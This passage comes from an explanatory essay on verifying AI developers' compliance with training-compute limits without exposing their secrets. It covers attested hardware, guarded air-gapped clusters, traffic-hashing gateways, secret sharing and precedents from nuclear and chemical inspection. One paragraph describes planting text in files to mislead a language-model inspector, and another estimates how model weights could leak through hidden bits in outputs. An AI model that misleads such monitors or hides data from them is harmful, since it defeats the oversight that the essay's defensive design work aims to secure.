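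Recent attacks have weakened the case for relying on these environments alone. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. With those keys, they could forge attestations, including ones that made unprotected work on Nvidia chips look protected. The manufacturers replied that they don't promise their products will withstand physical attacks. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published an attack on AMD processors that a machine's operator could carry out using only software. AMD issued patches.

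A bank that rents a cloud server can often accept the risk of physical attack, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers. Here the party with physical access might be the one under suspicion. If A kept the machine, A could forge a verdict clearing itself, and if B kept it, B could read A's records. Baker and colleagues were already pessimistic before these attacks. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind, and estimate that replacing four million flawed AI chips would cost about $120 billion. Replacing a few machines used only for checking would cost far less.

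The alternative is a jointly guarded cluster that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the developer controls the room around them. A's guards would watch the operators, check everyone for storage devices on the way out, and monitor every cable. A metal enclosure might also be needed to block radio signals. A guard could take a bribe, but A already runs that risk in its own data centres.

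| Danger | Trusted execution environment | Jointly guarded cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's maker has hidden a back door | Both sides have to trust the maker | Each side can bring machines that it trusts |
| A tampers with the machine to get a clean verdict | Keyholders rely on the chip to resist | Keyholders rely on their own guards and inspections |
| A keyholder copies A's records | A relies on the chip's encryption | A relies on its control of the room and the exit |
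| Someone bribes a guard | Does little harm if the chip is secure | Could defeat the whole arrangement |

The two approaches can also be combined by putting a protected processor inside a guarded room. An attacker would then have to defeat both, and the guards would make physical attacks like TEE.fail much harder.

### From saved snapshots to tapped cables

A sealed computer can only check the records it receives, so most of the design work concerns where those records come from. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a chip's built-in software would pause its work at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a "training transcript" with the data, settings and intermediate weights. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to exactly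 that copy. The two sides would then rerun parts of the training together without revealing the contents to the inspector.

An inspector would need to check only a small number of chips. Suppose A secretly continues a run for another 100 units beyond the gate, spreading the extra work over a year to occupy as few chips as possible. Even at peak speed, the extra work would need about 3,170 of A's 50,000 chips, or 6.3%. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of them will have saved at least one in any given month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 6% chance of holding incriminating evidence, so checking about 37 chips, or roughly three a month, would give a 90% chance of finding some. Snapshots from the first 100 units would not show a violation, because A could have stopped at the gate, so the method reliably catches only runs well above it.

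Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems, and did not build it. Chips also run other work, such as climate models, and the software could not reliably identify which jobs to record, so some chips would have to be exempt. A developer might also be able to construct a false transcript that passed the reruns. Baker and colleagues cite later research on extra tests to catch such forgeries.

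In 2025, Baker and colleagues put sealed checking into a wider framework. A verifier who wants to be sure that nobody broke the rules has to establish four things:

- The declared work really ran as the developer described it.
- That work followed the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips that amount to one.

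A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the scheme is only as strong as its weakest check. A sealed computer can handle the first two and, if it also receives sensor readings, help with the third, but it can't help with the fourth. The verdict could be just a yes or no, or also name the parts of A's declaration that need a closer look. This work is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and the guarded clusters it describes are still to be built.

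Two designs from 2026 move the recording device from the chips to the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes all traffic in both directions. The verifier gets the hashes, and the developer keeps the traffic itself in case someone asks to check it. Unlike the network tap in the zero-knowledge design, the gateway does not monitor traffic between machines, so it would not detect a hidden training run. It is meant to stop A from getting the results out unnoticed.

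The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Glass splitters copy the light in the fibre, so A can see exactly what the verifier's device sends and recalculate every hash. The device also has to remove hidden messages from the technical fields that accompany each packet of data. It overwrites some of those fields with random numbers. Each one combines a random number that A committed to with one from the verifier, so neither side can choose the result.

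A dishonest developer could still hide messages in the model's answers. Because of small rounding differences between chips, a rerun can't confirm every word exactly, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. On the same assumptions, A's 50,000 chips would take about three weeks to leak its 2.3-terabyte model. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

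So far the gateway exists only as a design and a simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at that speed, but nobody has combined the parts. If the device produces a hash for every fixed number of packets, B could count the hashes and see when A's customers were busiest. The arrangement suggested for A's record of training steps, with a neutral auditor and one combined root a quarter, would prevent this too.

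Cankaya's working draft adds the sealed room where the checking would happen. The room is inside A's own data centre, so the records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A check has four steps:

1. The verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends the list in through a link that carries data one way only.
2. A supplies the records that match those hashes.
3. At least three separate sets of machines, trusted respectively by A, the verifier and a third party, rerun the work and examine it. Fast AI chips do the calculation without being told what answer A claimed, so they can't fake a match. A much simpler device compares the two answers.
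4. If all the machines agree, the verdict leaves on a cable that A can watch. If they find no problem, it need only list the hashes they checked. If they do find one, it can also point to the suspicious records.

If 3,000 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of A's records are false. Cankaya hopes to use existing parts and keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%. But the proposal is a draft published to attract criticism, and nobody has built or attacked the complete system.

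A mismatch between the machines' outputs can leak information. Suppose the verifier's machine secretly gives a wrong answer whenever A has used 8-bit arithmetic. The machines' outputs then differ, they release no verdict, and the verifier learns A's method. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault and wants the parties to agree on how many faults to tolerate. But a machine that could spoil any one of 1,000 checks would convey about ten bits, so releasing one verdict for the whole batch would be safer.

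The draft has a single verifier. With five keyholders, each could bring its own machine, but then five machines would handle A's secrets and any one of them could block a verdict. Keyholders would do better to agree on one or two machines and exclude B's.

### What a clean verdict can miss

Confidentiality makes it harder to judge coverage, because the people who receive the verdict don't see the declaration and can't notice anything strange in it. Suppose A declares that it spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. Anyone who read that would wonder why an AI company was doing so much meteorology. A keyholder who sees only "compliant" would have no reason to ask, and a program that checks whether the simulations ran would pass them if they had.

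The machines in the sealed room could look for oddities themselves. Cankaya discusses using language models as inspectors, including a scheme called Agentic Witnessing in which the model reads private files and outputs only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A dishonest developer could plant text in the files to mislead the model. But A would have committed to its records long before, and the keyholders could recheck them later with better software, so A would have to mislead future inspectors too.

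A program can't find oddities in records that A never submitted. To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from factory to destruction and inspecting a random sample along the way. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or the work of around 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes aren't making weapons, had about 280 inspectors. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to find, so small hidden runs would remain possible.

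People are the other main source. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might have noticed a large secret project. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. An employee could also read the parts of A's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer that A had checked but whose screen A couldn't see. This would restore some of the human judgement that sealed checking removes. But it depends on at least one employee being willing to speak, and on AI not having replaced most employees.

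Nuclear inspectors have relied on outside information in the same way. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had not declared to the IAEA. Inspectors' reports on Iran's declared sites would not have covered it, however careful the inspections were.

Gaps in coverage can also add up. If the gate is 100 units of work, A might hide 60 on its known chips and another 60 on secret ones. Neither part would reach the gate, but the model would have used 120. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. With a limit of 50 units each, the two hidden parts couldn't total more than 100.

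### Splitting the key

Eventually a check will fail or an employee will make an accusation, and someone will want to see the records. If A holds the only readable copy, it can refuse to share it. Keyholders could treat a refusal as a violation, but A might instead claim that a fire destroyed the files. An encrypted copy outside A's control would prevent this, as long as no single party could decrypt it.

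Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in 1979, divides a key so that any three of five people can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. Suppose the key is 42 and all results are remainders after division by 101. A program picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and builds a formula that gives the key when x is 0:

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

The five keyholders receive the values for x = 1 to 5, which are 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. The first three can recover the key by calculating

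3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two keyholders can't narrow the key down at all, because for every possible key from 0 to 100, one formula of this kind fits both their values.

If one key encrypted all the records, opening one file would expose everything, so A could encrypt each day's records, or each type of record, with its own key. In threshold decryption, each keyholder applies its own share of the key to the file, and the combined results open only that file, so the keyholders don't need to rebuild the key in one place. They could send those results straight into the sealed room, where a program would receive the opened file before any person saw it.

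Splitting the key doesn't stop three keyholders from secretly agreeing to spy on A. To make that harder, a neutral auditor could hold the encrypted files and log each request before handing one over. The sealed room would also have to check that each encrypted file matched the hash recorded at the time, because A could have filled the copy with meaningless data. Storage would cost very little. Baker and colleagues estimate it at around 0.01% of the cost of the computing for records of what users asked a model. Old records could still be stolen, and some may contain medical or classified data, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them only briefly, perhaps for days, or storing only a random sample. A shorter period makes the records less useful when a suspicion arises months later.

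### From a failed check to an open file

A failed check may be due to a hardware error, or to software misjudging an unusual case. If an honest developer had a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, it would have a 64% chance of at least one within five years. Opening everything at the first alarm would therefore expose most honest developers before long. Cankaya wants a procedure that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves its details to others. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, which could be adapted for five keyholders as follows:

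1. **Ask.** A explains the failed check, perhaps by showing that a chip was faulty.
2. **Check more.** The sealed room examines a larger sample from the same days or machines and still returns only a verdict.
3. **Ask a narrower question.** The keyholders approve an additional test, such as whether a particular file was part of the training data.
4. **Let people look.** A's own engineers examine the disputed records first. If that settles nothing, the auditors do.
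5. **Pause.** In an emergency, A shuts down some or all of its chips during the investigation.

The parties should agree beforehand on what triggers each step. A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, is strong evidence, because A alone was responsible for keeping it. A few failed reruns are weaker evidence, so that trigger should allow for the normal rate of hardware errors. An anonymous accusation might justify the first two steps, but not the fourth unless other evidence supported it.

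Answers to many narrow questions can together reveal detailed information, just as repeated range proofs narrowed down a developer's total. The auditor should therefore log who asked each question, why they asked it, which files the program read and the answer. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can delete an entry without being detected. A should receive each entry immediately so that it can object if the questions start to go beyond their stated purpose. Early notice wouldn't let A destroy the evidence, because A can't access the encrypted copy.

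### Accusing a rival in order to spy

B might raise a suspicion it doesn't hold. To find out whether A's run has stopped, for example, B could send the auditor an anonymous tip that A was training on forbidden data that week, then ask whether A's chips were busy on each day. Even yes-or-no answers would give B the schedule that the scheme was meant to hide. Each question should therefore be about whether A broke a rule. If A is honest, the answer to "Did A use undeclared data?" reveals nothing about its schedule, but either answer to "Were A's chips idle on Tuesday?" reveals part of it.

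It also helps to keep the accuser out of the process. B could lose its vote on any request concerning A, so that three of the other four keyholders would have to approve it, and B would learn only the final finding. B would then gain little information from an accusation, but could still harm A. A pause would cost A about $2.4 million a day in idle chips, and the investigation would distract its engineers. Charging the accuser for a baseless request would discourage such accusations, but a heavy penalty might also deter a keyholder from raising an honest but uncertain suspicion.

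Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants faced a similar conflict between access and secrecy. The gas centrifuges in these plants can make fuel for power stations or, with different piping or longer processing, material for bombs. Their designs are secret for commercial reasons and because they could help others build bombs. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. Plant owners therefore didn't want inspectors to study the machines, but inspectors couldn't rule out weapons work without entering the centrifuge halls.

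In the early 1980s, the countries with this technology agreed with the inspectorates on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls typically four to twelve times a year, and the operator had to let them in within about two hours of a request. That was enough time to cover up something sensitive but not to rebuild the pipework. Inspectors followed an agreed route and didn't see inside the machines, but they could confirm that the pipes matched the declared layout and take measurements to check for highly enriched uranium.

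A similar visit to A's data centre could check the cabling, the number of chips and the seals on the meters without anyone looking at a screen. With four visits at random times in a year, there would be a 68% chance that at least one fell during a 90-day run. With twelve, the chance would be 97%. The inspectors would learn where the site was and roughly how large, so a neutral team would have to make these visits too.

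Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state that suspects another of violating it can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site there, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The accused state does have a right to "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. The inspectors' instruments have a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and doesn't show what else is in it. A company can therefore prove that it isn't making nerve gas without revealing the recipe for its pesticide. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

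The convention also has safeguards against abuse. Its 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. An inspection lasts no more than 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to extend it. The accuser may send an observer, but the accused state can refuse the observer. Afterwards the council can consider making an abusive accuser pay.

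As far as is publicly known, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has not been misused for spying, but it has never resolved a real suspicion either. Governments may have found such a public accusation too serious a step, or worried about what would follow if the inspectors found nothing. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, despite the treaty. The centrifuge visits were routine and involved no accusation, which made them much easier to carry out. Keyholders could likewise open a few randomly chosen files from every developer each year, inside the sealed room, so that opening a file would not by itself imply an accusation.
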